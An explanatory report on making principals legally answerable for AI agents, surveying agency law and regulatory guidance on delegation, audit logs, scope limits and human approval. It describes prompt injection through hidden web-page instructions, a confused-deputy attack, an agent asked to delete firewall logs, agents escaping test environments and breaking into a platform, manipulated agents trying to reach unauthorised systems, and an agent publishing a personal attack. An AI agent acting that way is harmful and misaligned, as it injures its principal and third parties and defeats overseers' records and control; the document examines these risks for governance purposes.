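# Making Principals Answerable for AI Agents: Signed Delegation, Audit Logs, Scope Limits and Human Checkpoints

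## How an AI agent's acts are traced to a person or firm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited supervision, to reach a goal that someone else has set. People and firms use agents to buy goods, book travel, write and run code, and send messages. If an agent causes a loss, nobody can recover the money from the software, which has no property or legal standing. Many lawyers and regulators therefore favour principal-based liability, the rule that the principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) is legally responsible for what the agent does. To use the rule, a claimant has to connect a particular act to a particular principal, which can be hard when software carried out the act. Supporting duties, such as signing the agent's instructions or keeping a log of its actions, are meant to supply the missing proof.

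### What an agent does when it acts

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. On its own, the model can draft an email, but a person decides whether to send it. An agent adds tools, which are functions that search the web, change files, send messages or make payments. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task is finished. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the agent may revise its intermediate goals after each result, so it can depart from what the user meant at any step.

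Yao cites a *New York Times* report of one such departure. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

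Outsiders can also deliberately make an agent depart from its user's request through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and does not always distinguish between them.

Suppose a firm has a purchasing agent that may order printer stock, up to $5,000 per order. While comparing prices, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to buy from a certain supplier. The agent then places eight $5,000 orders with that supplier, whose goods are worthless. The orders total $40,000, but none exceeds the limit.

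Those orders involve several parties. The user is the employee who typed the request for printer stock. The principal is the firm. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and sets its permissions. Here that is also the firm, but it would be a procurement service if the firm had hired one to run the agent. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. A relying party is any outsider that must decide whether to trust the agent's request, such as a shop receiving an order or a payment company asked to fund it.

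An agent's principal is not always obvious. The survey *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposed test based on who was involved in the agent's actions, who had the power to supervise them and who could control them directly. It also reports the legal scholar Lior's argument that an agent can have several principals at once, including the developer and the deployer.

### Legal routes from an act to a principal

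Agency law determines when one person's acts count as another's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US rules.

An agent has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do so. This authority can be implied as well as express. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. That choice is probably within the assistant's implied authority, since the boss stressed the urgency and left the method open.

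Each of the eight printer orders is within the firm's express limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar case under Indian law, in which a government department's agent may refund fees up to 5,000 rupees and grants a refund on a false premise. It treats the refund as within the agent's actual authority. By that reasoning, all eight orders bind the firm. The firm's lawyer would argue that authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes its employer wants, and that no sensible clerk would think the employer wanted eight maximum-size orders from an unknown seller because of instructions on a web page. That argument seems weak for the first order but rather stronger by the eighth.

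Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent has authority, provided the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives two cases that show how far this protection extends. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held that the email address showed some link to the company but not authority to make contracts, since otherwise even the night watchman could bind the firm. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), Edison's company had privately told its agent to offer singers only conditional pay. The agent instead offered the unconditional terms that were standard in the trade, and the company had to honour them because it had put the agent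 in a position where singers would expect such terms.

So if the purchasing firm has done something that suggests the agent has authority to buy, such as opening a trade account for it, a limit the firm keeps to itself gives it little protection against an honest seller. But a supplier that planted the hidden instructions cannot claim it reasonably believed the firm wanted its goods.

Under employer's liability, an employer answers for torts (civil wrongs such as carelessness or defamation) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to the American Law Institute, someone is an employee for this purpose if the principal can direct how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. An employee leaves the scope of employment by following an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all. This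 rule has little bearing on whether the printer orders are valid contracts, but it would matter more for another incident Yao describes, in which a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its contribution was rejected. The operator had not read the post before it went out.

A claimant can also allege negligence by the principal itself. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) separates negligent entrustment, which concerns the decision to deploy a system, from negligent supervision of it afterwards. A claimant against the purchasing firm could allege both, because the firm gave payment powers to software that reads the open web, set no limit on total spending, and did not look at the orders as they accumulated. Causation would be difficult to prove, because an outsider set off the events. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes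 statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered this kind of problem in 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it thinks a deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the deployer should have prevented the misuse. The claimant's case is stronger here because prompt injection is a familiar attack.

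### Why these doctrines apply only by analogy

In law, agency is a relationship between persons who both consent to it, and software cannot consent. DeMott concludes that a program is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Desai and Riedl add the practical objection that agency law disciplines human agents by making them liable when they exceed their authority, but a program has no money to lose and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit. They use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, but reject applying its rules directly to software.

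English law has the same gap. Vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong, applies only if the wrongdoer is a legal person who is also liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that there can be no vicarious liability for an AI tool, although an employer may be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. However, some duties are non-delegable, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI causes in breach of it, even if they were not negligent in using the AI.

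The choice of analogy can change who bears the loss. If the purchasing agent is a tool, the eight orders are the firm's, even though they were badly made. DeMott likewise argues that malfunctions neither the designer nor the user expected are unlike the "frolic" of an employee who goes off on private business, and that the user cannot escape responsibility by calling them that. Yao, however, does use the frolic comparison for cases where an agent changes its own intermediate goals without checking with the user. Whether the agent acted within its scope is then an open question again, and the loss might fall on the developer.

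Courts and legislatures have so far left little room for the defence that an AI agent acted alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, as Desai and Riedl recount. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers purchases by "electronic agents". Under the Massachusetts version (*Section 14*), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Individuals may escape a mistaken transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, but a firm buying printer stock should not count on this exception because it is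 for individuals.

### Why proof matters

All of this assumes the court knows whose agent it was and what the agent was allowed to do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to avoid liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Both arguments are stronger when records are missing. DeMott noticed the same problem with human agents. Sometimes the agent did have actual authority, but the principal regrets the deal and denies having given that authority, and the outsider cannot prove otherwise.

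In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identification to mean tying each AI action to a human principal. In their example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in cheaper agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

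The effect on behaviour follows from a standard formula in the economics of deterrence. Let *H* be the harm and *q* the chance that a claimant proves who is responsible:

Expected liability = *q* × *H*

Suppose a payment company has paid for the eight printer orders, the supplier has vanished with the money, and the purchasing firm denies that the orders were its own. The loss, *H*, is $40,000, and the firm could have prevented it by buying a $15,000 control. If *q* is 0.9, the firm's expected liability without the control is $36,000, so the control is worth buying. If *q* is 0.25, the expected liability is only $10,000, so the firm saves money by not buying the control, even though it costs less than the loss it would prevent. The firm breaks even at *q* = 15,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.375.

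The calculation favors the control because it treats the attack as certain. If the attack had a 50% chance of happening, *q* would have to reach 0.75 before the control paid for itself. It also assumes that the firm can pay and cares only about average cost. In theory a court could make up for a low *q* with a larger award, but at *q* = 0.25 it would have to award $160,000 for a $40,000 loss, which is hard to justify against a firm that was merely careless.

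Another problem is that the firm partly controls *q*. In the example, poor records that lower *q* from 0.9 to 0.25 reduce its expected liability by $26,000. This incentive to keep poor records is the main economic reason to make record-keeping a duty. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that action logs could help companies show that a user authorised an agent, so a company that expects to be the claimant has a reason to keep them.

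### What the supporting duties supply

Supporting duties each supply a different fact, and together they provide the proof and the limits needed to apply a liability rule. They do not assign blame.

| Duty | Fact it supplies | In the printer example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance metadata: data attached to an action or record showing which agent, model, instruction and inputs it came from | Where the act came from | The firm's agent placed the orders after reading a particular web page |
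| Signed delegation: a delegation token, which is a digitally signed record of who gave the agent authority, for what and until when | Who authorised the agent | The firm gave it authority to buy printer stock |
| Retained audit log: a time-ordered record of the agent's actions, kept so that others can check them later | What the agent did | It placed eight orders, one after another |
| Scope limits: bounds on the actions, resources, amounts and times the agent may use | What the agent was allowed to do | It could spend $5,000 per order, with no limit on the total |
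| Human checkpoint: a point at which the agent must stop until a person approves the next action | Who approved the act | Nobody did |

An investigator needs both a log of the agent's actions and the chain of permissions leading back to the principal, as Bucci and Lu explain in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. An agent may be able to send an order without having the authority to do so, and a record that the order went out does not show whether the agent had that authority.

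Bucci and Lu also warn that a technical credential usually records less than the principal intended. The firm presumably wanted useful printer stock at a fair price. But a token containing only the words "printer stock" and a $5,000 limit would be good evidence that the firm had authorised all eight orders, and would help the payment company collect.

Unlike the other duties, scope limits and checkpoints can also reduce the harm itself. A working cap of $10,000 a day would have stopped that day's buying after the second order, and a person asked to approve the third might have questioned the amount of toner.

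## What official bodies ask of firms that run agents

Governments and regulators now ask firms to carry out most of these supporting duties, but usually only as advice. The purchasing firm in the printer example could ignore nearly all of this advice without breaking a rule written for AI. Doing so would carry some legal risk, because someone suing the firm for negligence could use the advice as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

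### Advice, plans and law

The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them unrestricted access. Each firm has to judge for itself whether a task such as buying printer stock is low-risk.

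The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, asked industry how existing identity standards could apply to agents but set no rules. NIST plans to build a working example in its laboratories from commercial products, then publish the lessons in a practice guide. Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the project as "planned".

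The NIST project will at first cover only agents that organisations run on their own systems, because they can see and control more there. It leaves out how to identify outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might cover agents that deal with the public. This is a large omission for liability, because the purchasing firm could use NIST's guide to manage its own agent, but a relying party such as the payment company would get little help from it.

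Singapore launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. It builds on a general AI framework from 2020, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). It covers both firms that build their own agents and firms that use another company's. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

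For banks, insurers and other financial institutions, the main international text comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The FSB published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June with twelve recommended practices. The final version followed on 15 October and has more on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In the draft, the FSB called the practices a "menu" and said it did not intend to create an international standard. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors, so banks may find them hard to ignore.

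The UK government wants to legislate through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government was considering how the regime could deal with near misses and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

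A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, so the amendment alone does not specify exactly what a hospital or water company should record. A firm buying office supplies would probably fall outside the regime.

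### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. A firm that breaches the duties described here can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

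The rules class a system as high-risk because of its use, regardless of how freely it can act, and have no separate category for agents. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

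An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while the printer-buying agent would not. As a result, these provisions can require a firm to keep detailed records for an agent that ranks ten applicants but not for one that spends $40,000.

As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A firm needs to check the current text of the Act before relying on either pair of dates.

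### China, South Korea and Japan

China's binding 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content require companies that offer generation services to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. The label can help trace a document or image that an agent produced, but it does not show who told the agent to send it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on firms that offer "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, including human supervision and records of what the firm did to comply. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use. It relies on firms to cooperate and has no penalties for those that fall short. None of these three laws was specifically about agents when it passed.

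The table compares the main texts on each measure. It gives only headline recommendations for Singapore and the FSB. A dash means the measure is not among a text's main requirements.

| Text and date | Legal force | Provenance metadata | Delegation | Logs | Scope | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding, mainly for high-risk uses | Specific details for remote biometric identification | — | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Use according to the provider's instructions | People able to oversee, override and stop the system |
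| China's labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Hidden label naming the service provider | — | Six months in certain cases | — | — |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Binding | — | — | Documents showing compliance, for high-impact AI | — | Human supervision of high-impact AI |
| Singapore's agent framework, January 2026 | Voluntary | — | — | — | Limits on agents' powers | Human accountability at critical points |
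| Booth and colleagues for NIST, February 2026 | Questions only | Track prompts and data sources | How should an agent act on someone's behalf? | How can logs be tamper-proof? | How can access be minimal if tasks are unpredictable? | How can an approval be tied to a person? |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Voluntary | Record tools used and information retrieved | Signed commands, expiry times, recorded grants | Comprehensive, with no set period | Minimum access, checked at each request | Approval before high-impact actions |
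| Financial Stability Board, June and October 2026 | Voluntary | — | — | Documentation and records of AI use | — | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| UK Bill amendment, October 2026 | Not yet law | — | — | Planned duty to preserve evidence | — | — |

### Identity, provenance and delegation

An investigator has to know which agent placed an order before tying it to a firm. The five countries' agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with unique cryptographic keys that let other systems check where a message came from. A firm should list its agents in a registry and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on the list. If several agents share a key, the records may not show which of them acted, and anyone who steals the key can pass as any of them.

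Security engineers would call each of these agents a "principal", meaning an identity that a computer system can check. In law, the principal is instead the person or firm that an agent acts for. A registry entry for the purchasing agent would therefore not settle whose agent it was in law unless the entry also linked it to the firm.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want authorised commands to carry a cryptographic signature. They also advise firms to stop agents from changing their own privileges or passing on authority without approval. They want every delegation to have an expiry time and every grant to be recorded. Suppose a firm's finance director authorises a purchasing agent, which hands the price comparison to another agent for an hour. The record would list both grants, and the second agent's authority would end after the hour.

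An agent can use valid credentials to do something nobody authorised. The agencies imagine a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, because a trusted program uses its own powers to do an outsider's bidding. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions. In court, they would be good evidence that the company's agent made the payments, but not that anybody at the company wanted them.

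Booth and colleagues ask how to trace the agent's act back to a human authorisation. They use the term "non-repudiation" for having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an act. This is fairly simple for a single payment that a person signs. But the employee who asked for printer stock approved a goal and left the agent to choose the supplier, the quantity and the number of orders, so a signature on the request would not prove that the employee approved the fifth order.

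That difficulty leads NIST to also ask how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and whether its identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. A short-lived identity could tie the eight orders to one request for printer stock, while a fixed one would make it easier to follow the same agent across months of purchases. A firm could perhaps record both, but the concept paper leaves the choice open.

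Provenance metadata could help before an act as well as after it. Under NIST's plan, a firm would track the origin of prompts and data so that a system could use it when deciding whether to allow an action. For example, if the agent chose a supplier immediately after reading an unknown web page, the system might hold the order. The five-country guidance has more about records for later use: which tools the agent used, what it retrieved and where the main parts of its answer came from.

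### What to log and how long to keep it

The agencies' list of things to monitor includes users' prompts, tool calls, the agent's memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and any change to its identity or privileges. They want tool use recorded in a form that people can read, and exchanges between agents combined in one log. They acknowledge that agents produce very large logs, that much of the content is repetitive, and that important events are hard to find in them.

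The problem is worse when several agents work together. In another of the agencies' scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents each do part of a job, such as approving payments, and the result is wrong. Each agent has only a partial log, so an investigator cannot easily tell which component or design choice caused the error.

Logs also need protection from the agents. The guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to any part of a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

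They do not recommend any retention period. The EU AI Act does, through three linked provisions:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months.
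- **Article 26** places the same minimum on the deployer for the logs under its control.

Firms must keep these logs for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

The availability of usable logs can depend on who runs each part of the system. If a firm uses an agent hosted by its developer, the developer may hold most of the logs. The agent may also call a tool run by another company, and the five countries' agencies warn that such tools can operate outside what the firm monitors. The Act covers only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so it does not clearly cover activity in those tools.

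Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue, which in England is usually six years for breach of contract. If an employer's agent rejects a job applicant in January, the employer deletes the log in August, and the dispute reaches court the following year, the record of what the agent did may be gone even though the employer complied with the Act. A careful firm would match its retention period to the claims it might face, but a less careful one could cite the six-month figure to justify deleting its logs sooner.

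China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under the country's labelling rules, a service may give a user AI-generated content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service then has to log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months.

The most detailed statutory list of what a log should contain applies only to AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Article 12 requires these logs to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For an agent that spends money, the equivalent would be a record of the order, the web page that led to it and the employee who approved it. The Act does not require such a record for the printer agent.

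The UK government's factsheet on agentic AI resilience measures describes a planned duty to preserve evidence. Such a duty usually covers only the records that exist when an incident comes to light. It would stop a firm from deleting a damaging log, but it could not recover one that the firm never made or had already deleted. A preservation duty therefore works best alongside a duty to create logs.

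A claimant does not gain the right to see a log just because a firm keeps one. The EU AI Act lets authorities ask a provider for logs, but a private claimant generally has to rely on court disclosure or, in claims about defective products, on the EU's revised product liability rules.

### Limits on what an agent may do

The texts on agents broadly agree that firms should limit what agents can do. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists assessing risks and limiting agents' powers as the first of four steps in Singapore's framework. Under the much more detailed five-country guidance, an agent should have access only to the resources and operations that a task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Temporary credentials should expire when the job ends.

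The agencies also advise firms to check identity and authority at every request. In their customer-support scenario, a company gives an agent broad access when the agent starts up and never checks again. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool can then use the earlier permission to reach customers' accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

This would not have protected the purchasing firm, because each of its orders was within the limit. The agencies do recommend lists of approved tools and limits on an agent's use of computing resources, but not lists of approved suppliers or limits on total spending. A firm could therefore follow much of the guidance without restricting which suppliers its agent uses or how much it spends in total.

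In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent's access when nobody may know in advance what it will need. That uncertainty makes it hard to apply "least privilege", which means giving a user or program only the access it needs. Booth and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, an employee might be allowed to see a list of suppliers and a list of payments, but not a report that combines them and reveals a confidential deal.

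The FSB's work includes evidence that firms need such limits. DIGIT describes a case study of a large life insurance company, which found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent in the tests tried to delete data files. The case does not show how often agents do this in ordinary use, but it gives firms a reason to enforce limits outside the agent, where a manipulated agent cannot simply disregard them.

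The EU AI Act deals with scope less directly. Article 26 requires a deployer to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. An employer might breach the Act by using a hiring agent for a purpose the instructions exclude. But the article does not require the employer to set a budget for the agent or list the messages it may send.

### When a person has to step in

The five countries' agencies take the strictest position on human review. They tell firms to block agents from taking high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records, until a person approves them. People who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide could avoid review by classing its own action as minor.

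To choose those actions, a firm should consider how much damage each could do, how likely the damage is and whether anyone could reverse it. For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve the action. For high stakes, they want a person's approval as well. Under this test, a firm would probably not require approval for a single order of printer stock, but it might for repeated orders to a new supplier, since the money would be hard to recover.

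Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These people generally do not have to approve each action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

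The FSB asks for oversight in proportion to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's draft recommendations. For example, if a bank's agents made 10,000 payments a day and each check took one minute, the bank would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks to check every payment.

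These positions are compatible if only a few actions need approval and software monitors the rest. The five-country guidance also recommends automated monitoring and a second agent to check new tasks against company policy. Setting the approval threshold is difficult. If the purchasing firm required approval only for orders above $5,000, all eight orders would pass without review, but requiring it for every order would remove much of the benefit of having the agent.

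NIST asks how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves an action. Without such a link, a log might show that an action was approved but not whether the approval came from a manager, a colleague using the manager's account or another program.

### Where the texts agree and how few are binding

The official bodies want firms to know what their agents are doing and to involve people where a mistake would be serious, and several want records that an investigator could use. They differ on how firms should do this. The five-country agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, while the EU generally requires firms to have people who can intervene. The EU and China require firms to keep certain logs for six months, while the five-country agencies let each firm decide how long to keep them.

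Signed delegation has the least legal support. The five-country agencies recommend it and NIST is studying how to provide it, but neither can compel the purchasing firm to comply. The EU, Chinese and South Korean laws are binding, but none generally requires a firm to sign a record of the authority it gives an agent. If the purchasing firm denies that the eight printer orders were its own, the payment company cannot use those laws to argue that a signed record should exist, so it would have to demand one before accepting the agent's orders.

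## The view that existing law already holds the deployer responsible

Few of the duties in these official texts bind the purchasing firm. Several regulators think this matters less than it seems, because ordinary contract, negligence, consumer protection and data protection law already holds a deployer responsible for what its agent does. If they are right, nobody needs a special liability law for agents, and firms will keep good records because they expect to need them in a dispute.

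### The agent as a tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. He expressed this view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, after agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP, reports that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people and thought companies were doing so to avoid liability for outcomes they had caused. He said he did not think anyone would ask what to do about the tool if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it".

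Ferguson thought Congress should wait until product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient before considering new laws, and even then should not listen only to the established AI companies. In the meantime, the FTC would enforce existing law. Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, over incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments.

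Ferguson's earlier record fits the comparison with a tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC should not penalise the maker of a general-purpose tool because other people could use it to deceive. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025, under his leadership. In both cases he placed responsibility on whoever used the tool. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as well as having built them, so under this comparison OpenAI is responsible. If a firm buys an agent from a developer and sets it to work, the firm is responsible under the same comparison.

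However, Ferguson's example is easier than many real cases. Nobody at the purchasing firm told its agent to place eight orders with an unknown supplier. To cover that case, the view has to include tools that go wrong in use. The user's responsibility then depends on what they could have done to prevent the fault.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan goes further, arguing that this creates "a de facto federal standard", and predicts that companies would need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were enforced. But a chair's conference remarks are not binding, and Ferguson rejects detailed European-style rules. To penalise a firm under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency has to show an unfair or deceptive practice, and failing to keep a log is not automatically either.

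The prediction has some basis in how the FTC handles data security. In 2025 it accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of unreasonable security, citing inadequate logging and monitoring among other failings. The resulting order binds only GoDaddy, but missing logs might also count against a firm whose agent causes harm, even though no federal rule required the firm to keep them.

### The position of the UK regulators

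Four UK regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) take a similar position: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Its message, according to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), is that the law still applies to agents, and especially to the companies that offer them.

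According to the DRCF (2026), the regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November to describe their joint work and what they expected of firms bringing personal agents to market. Loosemore quotes their complaint that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open". Eight days later, the ICO commented on Meta's launch of an agent called Muse. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that Meta was responsible for complying with data protection law, "like any organisation developing or deploying AI agents". Meta had also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. So the ICO could hold Meta responsible under existing law, but its regular monitoring of how the product behaves depended partly on Meta's cooperation.

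The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is the plainest of the UK texts. It tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

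One of the CMA's examples is an agent that handles refunds. Suppose a shop gives customers 60 days to return goods, but its agent keeps rejecting requests made after 30. The CMA expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, notice the error and correct the agent's instructions quickly. The guidance does not mention keeping logs, although the reviewer would need a record of past refusals to check them.

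The comparison with an employee is imperfect, because English law has no vicarious liability for an AI tool. The CMA can still hold the business responsible, because consumer law places duties directly on it. A shop that treats its customers unfairly breaches its own duty, whether it uses a clerk or a program. It therefore makes little difference that Ferguson calls an agent a tool while the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent.

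Financial firms have more detailed guidance. The FCA says, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI", and relies on its existing rules. It published its expectations for agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an agent whether they build it or buy it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs.

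The FCA also expects firms to work out how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. Its separate advice to consumers describes approving each transaction or letting an agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A week later the regulator published examples of good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

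Albu also says that firms receiving requests from other people's agents should be able to establish whether they are dealing with an agent, what its user has consented to and what it may do. They should then consider whether to accept its payment instructions and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The payment company in the printer example would have benefited from asking these questions before paying for eight orders. But the FCA leaves each firm to work out how to get reliable answers.

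The regulators have not always sounded so confident in existing frameworks. In an April blog post, the DRCF said agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the law is clear about who is responsible but regulators struggle to see what agents are doing. The forum's earlier paper on the future of agents supports that reading. It calls for auditable records, limited permissions and human involvement that is more than rubber-stamping, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

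### The defence that the AI acted alone

The view had an early test in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline tried to blame its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page with the correct policy, under which the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction afterwards and was refused.

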